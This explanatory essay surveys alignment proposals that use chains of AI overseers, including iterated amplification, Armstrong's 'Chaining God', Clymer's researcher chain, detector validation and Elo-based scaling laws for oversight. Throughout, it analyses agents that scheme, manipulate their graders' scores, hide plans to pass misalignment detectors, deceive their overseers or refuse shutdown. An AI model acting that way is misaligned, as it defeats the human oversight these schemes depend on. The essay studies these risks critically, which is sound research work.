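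The chain will also stall if it reaches a level at which groups are no better than their members. The guest post assumes that a person above some threshold of general ability could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could, given enough time, memory and equally able assistants. It also assumes that some people are above the threshold. Nobody has shown that either assumption is true.

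The other conditions are that a group of aligned agents is aligned as a whole and that training produces an agent that keeps the group's goals. These conditions divide the inductive step into two parts that researchers can study separately, though Christiano expects almost all of the difficulty to be in one of them.

Rare failures could also become common as the rounds continue. If an agent gives a disastrous answer once in a million questions, a group that consults 1,000 copies of it will receive one in about 1,000 attempts. If the next agent inherits that failure rate, a group that consults 1,000 of its copies will receive a disastrous answer 63 per cent of the time. Christiano recognises this problem and says amplification may have to meet a stricter condition to prevent it. For example, H could ask three copies the same question and accept the majority's answer, although this helps little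 if the copies share the same blind spots.

### An overseer stronger than its trainee

When earlier versions of a system monitor later ones, the monitor is usually a little weaker than the agent it watches. In iterated amplification, by contrast, a group that includes many copies of Aₙ trains Aₙ₊₁, which at best matches the group. Christiano also wants the overseer to see how the trainee reasons. This could involve building an agent that shares numerical weights with the trainee and explains the trainee's decisions. With this information, a more capable overseer might notice that the trainee chose a harmless-looking action for its harmful side effect.

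This puts the overseer in a better position to judge a successor, but someone still has to trust the overseer. In later rounds, H will direct assistants whose work H cannot follow in detail, so the reflection problem moves from the new agent to the group that trains it.

An agent trained only to imitate the group's answers gets no reward for misleading the group, but an agent trained on the group's scores is rewarded for any answer that scores highly, including one that deceives the group. Christiano has also considered merging the sequence into one agent that improves continuously while helping to score its own work. This would be closer to ordinary practice, but the agent could learn to manipulate the scores in a way that rewarded further manipulation. To prevent this, designers could have an older version of the agent help with the scoring, or H could sometimes score answers without help.

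Training can be practical even with an expensive overseer, because the overseer does not have to examine every answer. In Christiano's example, measures to make the agent reliable add 10 per cent to the cost of training. The overseeing group costs 1,000 times as much to run as the agent but examines only one answer in 10,000, which adds another 10 per cent. He would be happy with the total increase of 20 per cent, but he gives these figures as a target, not a measurement.

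### The experiment of 2018

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested whether an agent could learn this way without access to the correct answers. They used five small algorithmic tasks and replaced the person with a program that could break up each kind of question. In one task, the agent is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item will be after many shuffles. To find its position after 13 shuffles, the program asks where it will be after six, asks where another six will take it from there, and then looks up the result of one more.

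| Task | What the agent has to find | Calls to the program that divides questions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | An item's position after up to 63 repetitions of a shuffle | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable among 64 that depend on each other | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by all points in a connected cluster | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
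| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

A neural network called X answered the subquestions, at first at random. X first learned to answer questions simple enough for the program to answer by looking up facts. The program could then use X's answers to solve slightly harder questions, which X also learned to answer. To reduce the number of calls to the program, another network learned to predict how the program would divide questions and combine answers, and this network produced most of the training data.

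For shortest paths, the program needed a way to improve on bad answers. It queried X twice for a good first step towards the destination, or replaced one suggestion with a random neighbouring point. If both suggestions were valid, it queried X again to find which was closer to the destination and kept that one. X's answers could therefore improve without anyone supplying the right route.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary supervised learning, in which the network trains on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown, but it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program for each task. This difference would matter if a person had to supply the information, because demonstrating individual steps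 is much less work than solving millions of complete problems.

X was always less accurate than the group it imitated. The group answered harder questions by combining X's answers to easier ones, and was slightly less accurate on the harder questions than X was on the easier ones. If a group needs two correct answers and each is right 99 per cent of the time, the group will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The errors stayed small enough for learning to continue across the few levels of difficulty in these tasks.

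The experiment provides good evidence that this kind of training can be stable when the agent's teacher keeps changing, but almost no evidence about alignment, because every question had a definite answer and X had no goals it could hide. Christiano and colleagues note that the results do not show whether people can break interesting real tasks into parts, or whether a model could learn how they do it. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei described the work as preliminary and said they expected later versions to use feedback from actual people.

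A later test with language models supports one part of the idea. *EnsemW2S* (2025) trains several weak models on material that people can label and combines their predictions one token, or fragment of text, at a time. The combined predictions are then used to train a stronger model, which improved on material both similar to and different from the training data. This suggests that a group of weak supervisors can provide a useful training signal. But the method doesn't divide questions into parts, and the model being trained is stronger than its supervisors from the start, which is the situation Christiano wanted to avoid.

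### Whether a group keeps its members' goals

In 2018, a researcher at MIRI raised a series of objections, and Christiano answered each one. The central objection is that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned. The critic cited the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The replies can show an understanding of Chinese that the person lacks, and the person cannot use them to say what they want to order in a restaurant. Similarly, thousands of decent people could each carry out a small part of a harmful computation without any of them understanding enough to object.

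Christiano answered that he does not assume aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment results from particular kinds of optimisation, where a system searches effectively for something its designers did not want. He hopes to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that amplification works only if the group can be made more capable without one. His reply makes the claim more precise, but it does not explain how H could tell which combinations are safe once the work is too complicated to follow.

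The critic also doubted that many agents with limited understanding could together understand something difficult. Suppose each agent works for one day, starting out knowing arithmetic and learning some algebra by the evening. The critic could not see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus, unless they were mechanically running a program that none of them understood. Christiano expected such groups to be able to do even harder things, and suggested looking for simple tasks on which he and the critic would predict different results. He agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting H think for an unlimited time, but thought that people with unlimited time to think would eventually reach good enough answers.

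Another objection concerns imperfect imitation. The critic thought perfect imitation was the most promising part of the scheme, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be equally trustworthy. The safety of an imperfect copy depends on how it differs from the person. An agent that behaves like a particular person but is slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. An agent that people merely cannot distinguish from a human could differ in any way they fail to notice. For example, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does not also make the computer's memory send out a telephone signal.

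Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible but said he did not depend on it. He wanted the stronger overseer to detect hidden purposes, and other techniques to identify situations where the agent might behave badly. An imperfect agent would still make many mistakes, but he hoped these would make it less competent rather than misaligned. He considered both parts of this plan hard and said he would largely give up on the approach if either proved impossible.

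The critic's argument that imitation is hard is a problem for the base case. A person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. A Go program that played exactly like a particular historical master would be harder to build than one that could beat him. A system able to imitate people closely enough to start the chain might therefore already be powerful enough to deceive them. Christiano's general answer is that designers would keep the agents aligned from the beginning, with only a small gap at each stage between the most capable aligned overseer and the agent in training. This is more convincing for later rounds than for A₀, whose only overseer is a person.

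Christiano and the critic agreed that a very large increase in cost would make the scheme useless. The critic had thought Christiano might train a million different predictors and compare them to find the honest ones. But Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much, and by then he was more hopeful about verifying agents and making their reasoning transparent. He also thought that most of the difficulties would affect other machine learning approaches too, and that research on tiling agents or decision theory would not make them much easier.

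### Solving problems in ten-minute shifts

Part of this disagreement is about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces, which researchers can test without building an AI. Ought, a non-profit organisation, studied whether people could solve a complex problem by breaking it into parts that others could solve without knowing the whole problem. It called this research "factored cognition". Short tasks suit iterated amplification because designers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years.

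*Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem and then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen them. An early description of the game includes a suggested problem about cube numbers. The digits of 345³ = 41,063,625 can be rearranged to form two other cubes, and the players have to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes. The person who chose the problem was 75 per cent confident of solving it alone in five hours, but did not expect to make much progress in ten minutes.

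The relay teams solved some of their problems, but less efficiently than a single person would have. One player sometimes received a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole shift reading it. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had already identified a separate task. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

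The time needed to catch up explains much of the inefficiency. If a problem requires five hours of useful work and each player spends r minutes of a ten-minute shift reading, the team needs 300/(10 − r) shifts. That is 30 shifts if reading takes no time, 60 if it takes five minutes and 300 if it takes nine. If reading takes the whole shift, the team never finishes. At least one team noticed this and proposed in its notes that some players should only organise the document for later players.

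An organiser of the experiment thought it was weak evidence about factored cognition in general. The teams did not find the problems easy, but the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software might have been the reason. The relay also differed from Christiano's scheme, because the players worked in a single line and no trained assistant became better at the subtasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* also lists later work, including a January 2020 report on experiments in which people evaluated structured arguments about film reviews in separate steps. One critic of amplification has since concluded that Ought's approach did not work at all. The relay does not support such a strong conclusion, since its teams did solve some problems, but it also provided no evidence that dividing up hard thinking is easy.

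### Work that resists division

The same critic argues that some work cannot be divided well, however skilled the people are. The critic was responding to a later proposal for a chain of simulated researchers, in which several copies, each able to work for three months, produce what one researcher could do in six months.

Running the copies at the same time does not help if each stage of the work depends on the one before. Suppose a calculation applies the same scrambling rule a million times and no shortcut exists. A thousand copies cannot each do a thousand stages at the same time, because no copy can start stage 1,001 without the result of stage 1,000. In theory, any fixed logical calculation can be done in two layers of parallel operations, but the number of operations may grow exponentially with the size of the input. Checking whether an odd number of 60 switches are on takes 60 steps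 if one goes through them in order, while the two-layer method needs a separate test for each of the 2⁵⁹ combinations with an odd number on, which is more than 500 quadrillion tests.

The copies could instead work one after another, which Christiano and colleagues explicitly allow. Each copy would then have to pass on everything its successor needed to know, as in the relay. A researcher who has thought about a problem for three months may understand it in such detail that someone else would need another three months to learn the same from notes. Communication therefore limits amplification more seriously than the need to work in sequence does.

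Designers could avoid both limits by dividing the work so finely that each copy performs a single logical operation and passes on one bit. A large enough group could then carry out any computation, but no member would understand what the group was doing, so the members' good intentions would not influence the result. The pieces therefore have to be small enough for one agent to handle but large enough for that agent to see their purpose, and some problems may not divide into such pieces.

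Distillation helps to some extent, because once A₁ has learned to answer a question directly, it no longer needs to pass notes between assistants, and H can use it like a single expert. But A₁ learns by imitating good answers from H and the current assistants, and they can't produce one if the problem depends on an insight that no arrangement of those assistants can reach.

Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often do much better than individuals, even though their members compete for status and pursue different interests. Copies of an agent that each try only to answer the question they are given should be easier to coordinate. Critics accept that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well, but they doubt that every problem can be divided. A project that depends on solving a hundred problems still fails if people can't divide one of them.

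It is also unclear how much of the trouble in organisations comes from conflicting interests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe, although they trusted one another to be honest. They saved most of this time by agreeing that anyone could take a risk if they paid the others a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Negotiating had been difficult because nobody knew how much an activity was worth to someone else. Copies with identical goals could have the same problem if each has seen different information. However, labour is much cheaper in an amplified group, so the copies could discuss their decisions far more than a household or a company could.

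A very large group of assistants may also select for persuasive mistakes. Suppose that an assistant far down the tree of subquestions ignores its task and replies that H, the person at the top, urgently needs to hear some false but convincing argument. Most such messages will go no further, but the most convincing may pass from one level to the next. With ten subquestions at each of six levels, a million assistants answer the smallest questions. If one in 100,000 makes this kind of mistake, each question H asks will produce about ten such messages. Experiments could catch some of the false claims, but it is much harder to test the claim that a new agent shares its designers' goals.

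## Chains in which each agent checks the next

In iterated amplification, a person directs the training of every new agent, including agents whose work the person cannot follow. Stuart Armstrong's earlier paper *Chaining God* (2007) proposed a chain in which people judge only the first agent. They build an AI that they can understand and trust, and that AI examines a slightly more capable one and vouches for it. The second AI vouches for a third, and so on up to an AI that no person could understand. In the abstract of a talk, Armstrong said this approach reduces the hard problem of friendliness (making a very capable AI good for humanity) to the somewhat easier problem of trust.

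### Armstrong's rules

The AI at the top would help people choose the values it should act on. In *Chaining God*, the message announcing the paper to a mailing list, Armstrong (2008) argues that people are very bad at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging whether they like those consequences. The AI would therefore predict the consequences of adopting a particular moral system, and people would decide whether they wanted them. People can do this only if the AI describes the consequences honestly, so they need the chain of weaker AIs to check it.

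TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, in *AGI Chaining*, a wiki entry about the proposal, report that Armstrong limits the size of every step. An agent may make its successor more capable only to the extent that it can still understand the result. He also considers what people should do if the chain goes wrong:

- If an agent at any level declares itself untrustworthy, or another agent accuses it, the chain gathers diagnostic information and people start again from scratch.
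- If the chain passes its integrity checks but still behaves in an untrustworthy way, people also start again from scratch.
- If the chain refuses to shut down and can prevent people from forcing it to, they can only negotiate and hope for the best.
- If the chain keeps failing, or an agent reports that the chain is holding back further progress, people can accept the limit or use an agent they cannot trust. They will at least have done some safe research.
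- If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, people are probably doomed.

In Alex_Altair's early version of *AGI Chaining*, each AI stays at the same level of intelligence after producing a successor, so that it can still talk to its makers. A seed AI that rewrites itself leaves no intermediary, because each version replaces the last.

Restarting a long chain from scratch after every visible failure adds many steps. If each step had a 5 per cent chance of a visible failure, completing a ten-step chain would take about 13 steps on average, including those in abandoned attempts, and a hundred-step chain would take about 3,360. Armstrong's limit on the size of a step makes the chain longer and so increases the work lost to restarts. Going back only one step would take much less work, but it would leave in place any earlier agent whose hidden fault had caused the failure.

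Armstrong concedes other drawbacks. Supervision at every level slows development, and after each restart people must begin again with an AI simple enough for them to understand. The AI at the top may also have to wait for consent from the bottom of the chain before it acts. He thinks the chain is unlikely to produce anything close to the best possible future because it learns only from present human values. In his announcement, he called the procedure "political and imperfect", since the result depends on decisions people make along the way. He was aiming for a very good outcome that did not kill anyone, rather than an ideal one.

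These rules cover failures that somebody notices. But if the third AI deceives the second, the second will pass on a false assurance in good faith, and everyone below will believe it. Preventing this depends on how well each agent can examine the next.

### A researcher with more and more time

In 2025, Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed a chain in which every agent imitates a person. The first agent does what a leading alignment researcher would do in three months. It builds an agent that can do what the same researcher would do in six months, which builds a twelve-month agent, and so on up to many decades. The chain is short because the working time doubles at each step. Seven steps lead from three months to 32 years, and twelve lead to 1,024 years.

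Many copies of the three-month agent would work together to train the six-month agent, as in iterated amplification, so the scheme has the same difficulty with problems that people cannot divide into parts. Clymer was willing to bet that ten copies of the three-month agent could also check whether the new agent was as competent as a researcher with six months to work.

The comparison becomes harder later in the chain. Developers can find out what a researcher achieves in six months or even 30 years, but nobody has worked on a problem for 500 years. After about the seventh step, the agents would have to imitate someone who has never existed, and could only estimate how that person's views would develop.

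Clymer favors small steps because developers can test an agent only on tasks they can judge, but want to use it on tasks they cannot. Moving directly from one to the other, as in direct design, would be a large distribution shift. If the tasks become only slightly harder, he argues, a well-behaved agent should not suddenly change unless it was scheming, which means behaving well in tests so that it can pursue other goals later. Each agent's two main jobs would then be to build a competent successor and to make sure that the successor is not scheming.

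Small errors could still accumulate. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a gentle push but goes over the rim after a hard one. Agents in the chain would have to provide this correction by repairing one another. He suggests making the agents varied, so that they are likely to go wrong in different ways and at different times. Those still working properly could find faults in the others by watching their behaviour or using lie detectors, and fix them.

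A simple calculation shows how much depends on these repairs. Suppose that alignment fails once an agent's goals have drifted by three units, and that going from three months to 32 years causes seven units of drift in total. A single jump would exceed the limit. With seven steps of one unit each and no repairs, the drift reaches the limit at the third step. If the agents remove half of the drift after each step, it never reaches two units, but if they remove only a tenth, it passes three at the fourth step. Small steps therefore help only if repairs keep the drift below the limit, and Clymer does not know whether the agents could do this.

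The agents also need to know what a sound agent looks like. If the goals of most agents have drifted in the same direction, an agent that has kept its original goals will look faulty to the others, and they may "repair" it.

### Changes that do not involve scheming

One critic disputed the claim that only scheming could cause a large change in behaviour. A kind and well-behaved musician who took charge of a country's economy might do great harm without ever having faked kindness, because the job needs skills that the musician lacks. Similarly, an AI might behave better than any person in familiar situations but reason badly about new moral questions.

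Clymer replied that the agents would not need to settle new moral questions when the stakes were high, because developers would train them to follow instructions. Developers could forbid obviously bad actions, such as seizing power, and postpone decisions they were unsure about. The critic answered that agents responsible for almost every decision about their successors would have to use judgement even when following instructions. Having agents check one another may not help, because two agents can disagree about a moral question whether both reason well or both reason badly.

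Another commenter pointed out that when instructions are passed up a chain, a more capable agent often notices ambiguities that the previous agent missed, and asks what the designers meant. If the previous agent cannot answer correctly, adding more agents does not supply the missing information. People may not be able to answer either, because they often do not know exactly what they want.

A follow-up, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025), requires only that agents are not "egregiously misaligned". They may flatter people a little, for example, but they must mostly try to do their job, as human employees do. A critic replied that many kinds of agent could fall between one that earnestly tries to help and one that plots against its designers. An agent might be unsure what it wants, or have goals that depend heavily on its surroundings, such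 as a wish for status. The critic saw no reason why a group of such agents would correct one another towards the goals their designers intended.

Clymer answered that people have mixed motives too, but human institutions often improve over time. For example, people set up governments to deal with corrupt companies, and new agencies to deal with problems in governments. He also thought developers could make AI agents more law-abiding than most people. The critic thought this comparison was too optimistic, because people know from long experience how human goals change, while an AI's goals could change in much stranger ways than a lawyer becoming a monk or a monk becoming a hippy. An agent that acts as if it cares about the law today might not keep that goal after thinking about it for the equivalent of decades. This objection is especially serious for Clymer's chain, whose purpose is to give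 agents far more time to think.

### Control is lost, but trust is meant to survive

Clymer distinguishes controlling an agent from trusting it. Controlling an agent means restricting its options so that it cannot do serious harm even if it wants to, while trusting it means relying on it to behave well when it could do otherwise. He calls an agent trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour in use in every respect that matters for safety.

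Each step requires both control and trust. The three-month agent can control the six-month agent during short test tasks, but it must trust the six-month agent to build the twelve-month agent, because it cannot supervise all that work. By the end of the chain, people have no control over the agents doing centuries of research. Clymer argues that people can still have good reason to trust those agents if every agent in the chain was trustworthy and checked its successor properly.

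Yudkowsky compared the plan to a government in which people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. The first group is supposed to stay in charge and receive honest reports. Clymer accepted the comparison if "creating" replaced "controlling". This change matters because people who choose how to train an agent can influence its goals as well as its opportunities. But the comparison is still fair in one respect, because they need to recognise whether the training has worked and can be fooled about it.

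Trust also does not pass along a chain automatically. A person may trust a doctor's honesty without trusting the doctor's choice of accountant. For trust to reach the last agent in Clymer's chain, each agent must judge successors well and report honestly what it finds.

### Answers that people cannot verify

Yudkowsky imagined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy training an AI on its own publications and rewarding answers that its staff considered good. In his example, its forecast of when AI would match people was badly wrong, and whenever it held an essay contest to find its mistakes, the judges gave the prize to someone who reassured them. He asked how it could use such judgements to train an AI that would tell it the truth. Commenters objected that he had presented the middle of a wide range of dates as a doctrine, but his question does not depend on that example, and he said it applied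 equally to his own institute.

Standard machine learning can turn an ability to check solutions into an ability to produce them. But if the checker can't tell good alignment research from bad, training may produce an AI that exploits the checker's weaknesses. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised a similar concern, which Clymer summarises as "garbage in, garbage out". Judging research is usually easier than doing it, but perhaps only slightly. In 2021, for example, many people could not tell whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about how fast AI would take off.

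Clymer proposes rewarding good ways of forming beliefs instead of particular conclusions. Human graders would look at how an agent responds to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would choose questions they have no strong opinions on, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions, let them do the equivalent of many months of research and debate, and combine their conclusions. They could also withhold all data from after 2020 and test whether the agents make superhuman forecasts or rediscover the main research results of later years.

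This proposal does not require people to know the right answer beforehand, so it answers the simplest form of Yudkowsky's objection. An agent that reasons well about student loans may also reason well about AI. But an agent that aims to make its reasoning look sound to the graders would earn the same rewards as one that aims to find the truth. The first agent could discover a great deal about the minimum wage but tell politicians only what suited their ideology. Clymer agrees that the method fails if agents are egregiously misaligned at the start or become so as their research grows more complex.

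Critics added that the worst mistakes in research are subtle ones that make bad work look good. One found that correcting errors in a language model's code or mathematics could take longer than doing the work without the model. Clymer replied that agents trained to improve their own work would look for these errors and find those that people can identify. This reply does not address errors that people cannot identify. A critic also warned that an agent might recognise when it was doing original research that nobody could evaluate, and behave differently. Hiding this from the agent would require severely limiting its knowledge, which could make it much less useful as a researcher.

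AI agents can already do some alignment research when people can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced these failures, and the improvement extended to a held-out benchmark. This is evidence that an agent can help repair another model. But the researchers chose these failures because public benchmarks already measure them, whereas Yudkowsky's objection concerns work that nobody can reliably measure.

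*Can we safely automate alignment research* treats such failures of evaluation separately from scheming. An honest agent can give a bad answer that its trainers mistake for a good one, and a scheming agent can do the same deliberately. Better ways to judge research would help with the honest agent's mistakes, but they would not be enough for an agent that chooses when to cheat.

### If the first agent is already scheming

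Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train a machine to imitate him without making it dangerous. He thought a mind of that ability would begin to reflect on itself and become more coherent. If developers could not get trustworthy work from it, Clymer's plan would fail at the first step. Clymer would not be surprised if such agents became dangerous by default, but he thinks researchers can study the problem and learn to prevent it. He considers this most of the problem that people need to solve.

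Another critic expected developers to detect scheming in the first three-month agent, and asked what they should do then. They might train the agent whenever a detector finds suspicious reasoning, until it finds no more. But the agent could pass the detector by either giving up its plans or hiding them, and the critic thought hiding them would be much easier. The training would then mainly make the agent better at scheming, so the sensible response would be to stop.

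Clymer suggested that developers use two detectors, training against one and using the other to check whether the scheming had really gone away. If the agent learned to fool a detector, they could look for a more robust one or try a different kind of training, such as making the agent corrigible from the beginning. The critic replied that developers would mostly be unable to tell whether they had reduced the scheming or only lost the ability to detect it. Ordinary engineering improves by trial and error, but here a failed trial can look like a success. Clymer agreed that such work would be difficult and require constant suspicion.

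Other commenters suggested ways to respond without training the agent further. Developers could isolate the scheming agent, never deploy it, and use earlier agents to study how its reasoning arose. If they could not separate the scheming from the abilities they needed, they would abandon the plan.

### Selecting models with a test instead of training on it

A detector can also help developers choose between training methods. They train a model without the detector, then use the detector to test it. If the model fails, they discard it and train a new one by a different method. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that this is much safer than training a model to pass the test.

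In his example, 10 per cent of models are aligned. The test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, it passes nine of the ten aligned models and nine of the 90 misaligned models, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If developers instead reward models for passing, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, almost every model will pass. A pass then provides no information, so a model that passes probably still has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

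MacDermott compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase, the first person who succeeds probably speaks French. If Bob uses the same test but advertises the phrase and the prize, people who don't speak French have both a reason and a chance to look up the translation.

One commenter objected that selection also favours scheming that the test misses. It does favour the nine misaligned models that pass in MacDermott's example, but unlike training on the test, it does not turn the other 81 into models that pass. Developers can still gradually adapt to the test if they use earlier results to decide what to try next, but MacDermott says that in ordinary machine learning this is far less of a problem than training on the test directly.

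The benefit depends on having a good test and enough methods that work. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. Several independent tests would help. In the original example, a model that passed two independent tests of the same quality would have a 90 per cent chance of being aligned.

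Training methods are not independent, however, because the same community of researchers devised them and may have made the same mistake in all of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all their methods work and a 90 per cent chance that none do. If the first model passes MacDermott's test, it has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. But if the first fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10 per cent chance, because the earlier failure is evidence that none of the methods work. Developers who keep training models until one passes would therefore be too confident that it is aligned.

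*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, uses Bayes' rule to show that keeping the test out of training is not always best. The odds that a model which passes is aligned are

odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned).

Training on the test usually makes the second factor worse, but it might improve the first. For example, rewarding good behaviour early in training, before a model's values are fixed, might raise the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent. Even if every model then passed the test, a passing model would have a 60 per cent chance of being aligned, compared with 50 per cent under selection. Nobody knows whether early training has such an effect on highly capable models.

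Selection can also be expensive. In MacDermott's example, 18 per cent of models pass, so developers need to train between five and six on average to find one. At the reply's illustrative figure of $10 billion per training run, this would cost about $56 billion. The reply recommends using good tests on models that developers never intend to deploy, to learn which training methods to abandon. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise suggests using detectors to study ways of preventing or removing misalignment, and notes that a more robust detector would be more useful for this.

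These proposals give developers an option other than to stop or to train the warning sign away. They only partly answer the critic's concern, because someone must first establish how often the detector misses a scheming agent. Developers can test the detector on models they have deliberately misaligned, but a detector that catches those models may still miss an agent that learned to scheme in another way.

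### How much the first agent must be able to do

Clymer does not expect anyone to use this exact chain of simulated researchers, which he says is probably very inefficient. He says he chose it because a concrete example makes disagreements easier to find. He expects people to train agents smarter than themselves mainly on tasks with checkable answers, with some further training on tasks that are hard to judge. Early successors would use much the same methods, and later ones would find better methods that people don't need to invent beforehand.

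He therefore argues that successors may remain safe if the first agents are competent, are not scheming and can keep one another aligned. The exchange does not show that agents could keep one another aligned over many steps, and the examples of the musician and the ambiguous instructions are reasons to doubt it. Under this plan, people can influence the later steps only through the agents they start with, so most of their work is in the base case, where they must rule out scheming and make sure that the first agents can judge successors well.

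The researcher who thought the base case much easier than the inductive step was considering a first agent only slightly smarter than an existing language model. Clymer's first agent, however, has to match a leading researcher over three months. A weaker first agent would be easier for people to test and less able to deceive them, but it would be a worse judge of its successor.

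## Nested oversight: when many small steps beat one large one

Clymer prefers small steps to one large one, but he does not give a best size for them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model for finding it. Their "nested scalable oversight" is Armstrong's chain with a probability attached to every step. Each AI that passes its overseer's check becomes the overseer of the next.

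Regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies. In the United States, aircraft must have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 hours of flight, and a nuclear reactor must have less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years. Claims about the safety of AI chains had mostly been qualitative, so Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how often such a chain would fail.

### Rating overseers and their opponents

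The model treats each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger agent that tries to defeat oversight. Because every game ends in a win for one side, the players can have Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to predict results. If the overseer is rated A and its opponent B, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the ratings. Players with equal ratings each win half of their games, and a player rated 400 points lower wins one in 11, or 9.1 per cent.

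Each AI has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and both depend on its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill at any game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level x₁, an AI is too weak to play, as a toddler is at chess. Above x₁, its skill rises in a straight line. Above a higher level x₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, as two competent adults do at noughts and crosses. For an AI of general ability x, the rating is

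- E₁ if x is at most x₁
- E₁ + m(x − x₁) if x is between x₁ and x₂
- E₂ if x is at least x₂.

The slope m is the number of points an AI gains at the game for each point of general ability.

They tested this on a game in which two players take turns counting up by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who can stop at 1, 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win, so ability beyond what is needed to find this strategy doesn't help. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings were flat at first, then rose, then flattened again, although some of the weaker models did not fit this pattern well.

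The flat stages have little effect on the choice of steps. An overseer on the upper flat stage gains nothing by handing over to a more capable one, so a single step is best there. The rest of the model therefore uses only the sloping part.

### Success over a whole chain

Let the general gap, G, be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final target. Let the domain gap, D, be the target's rating as an opponent minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. In a chain of n equal steps, each step covers G/n points of general ability. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

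If both slopes are 1, an overseer outrates an equally capable opponent by G − D points, which is its built-in edge. In the chain, though, its opponent is always G/n points more capable, so the overseer is behind by G/n − (G − D) points at every step. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

P(n) = [1 + 10^((G/n − (G − D))/400)]⁻ⁿ.

Suppose the general gap is 500 and the domain gap is 300, which gives the overseer an edge of 200. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15.1 per cent of the time. With two steps, it is 50 points behind each time and wins each game with probability 1/(1 + 10^0.125), or 42.9 per cent, so the chain succeeds 18.4 per cent of the time. The table compares this case with one in which both gaps are 400, so the overseer has no edge.

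| Steps | Gaps 500 and 300: each step | Gaps 500 and 300: whole chain | Both gaps 400: each step | Both gaps 400: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 13.5% | 36.0% | 1.7% |

Two steps are best in the first case and one in the second. Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer by reducing the opponent's lead in general ability. But even when the steps are so small that this lead almost disappears, an overseer with an edge of 200 wins at most 76 per cent of its games, and one with no edge wins at most half. A very long chain therefore almost certainly fails in both cases.

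This shows how quickly the risk of a step falls as the step shrinks, which the basic arithmetic of compounding risk does not. In this model, the risk falls towards a floor above zero that depends on the overseer's edge.

Splitting never helps without an edge. Let a be the odds against the overseer in a half-size step, so that the odds against it in a full step are a². One full step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + a²), and two half-size steps both succeed with probability 1/(1 + a)², or 1/(1 + 2a + a²). The second denominator is always larger, so two steps are less likely to succeed. When both gaps are 400, a is about 3.16, and the chances are one in 11 for one step and one in 17.3 for two.

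The chances of success in the table are all too low to meet aviation safety standards. Even with the best number of steps, which is three, a chain would need an overseer with an edge of about 745 points to have a 90 per cent chance of crossing a general gap of 500. That edge means beating an equally capable opponent 98.6 per cent of the time.

### When more steps help

An edge is necessary for splitting to help, but it is not sufficient. If the overseer's edge is e points, write r for 10^(−e/400), the odds against it when it faces an equal. Comparing P(1) with P(2) shows that two steps are better only if

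G > 800 log₁₀(2/(1 − r)).

Splitting the gap into smaller steps helps only if the gap exceeds 373 points with an edge of 200, or 528 points with an edge of 100. Splitting a gap of less than about 241 points makes the chain less safe, however large the edge is. If two steps are no better than one, no larger number of steps is better either.

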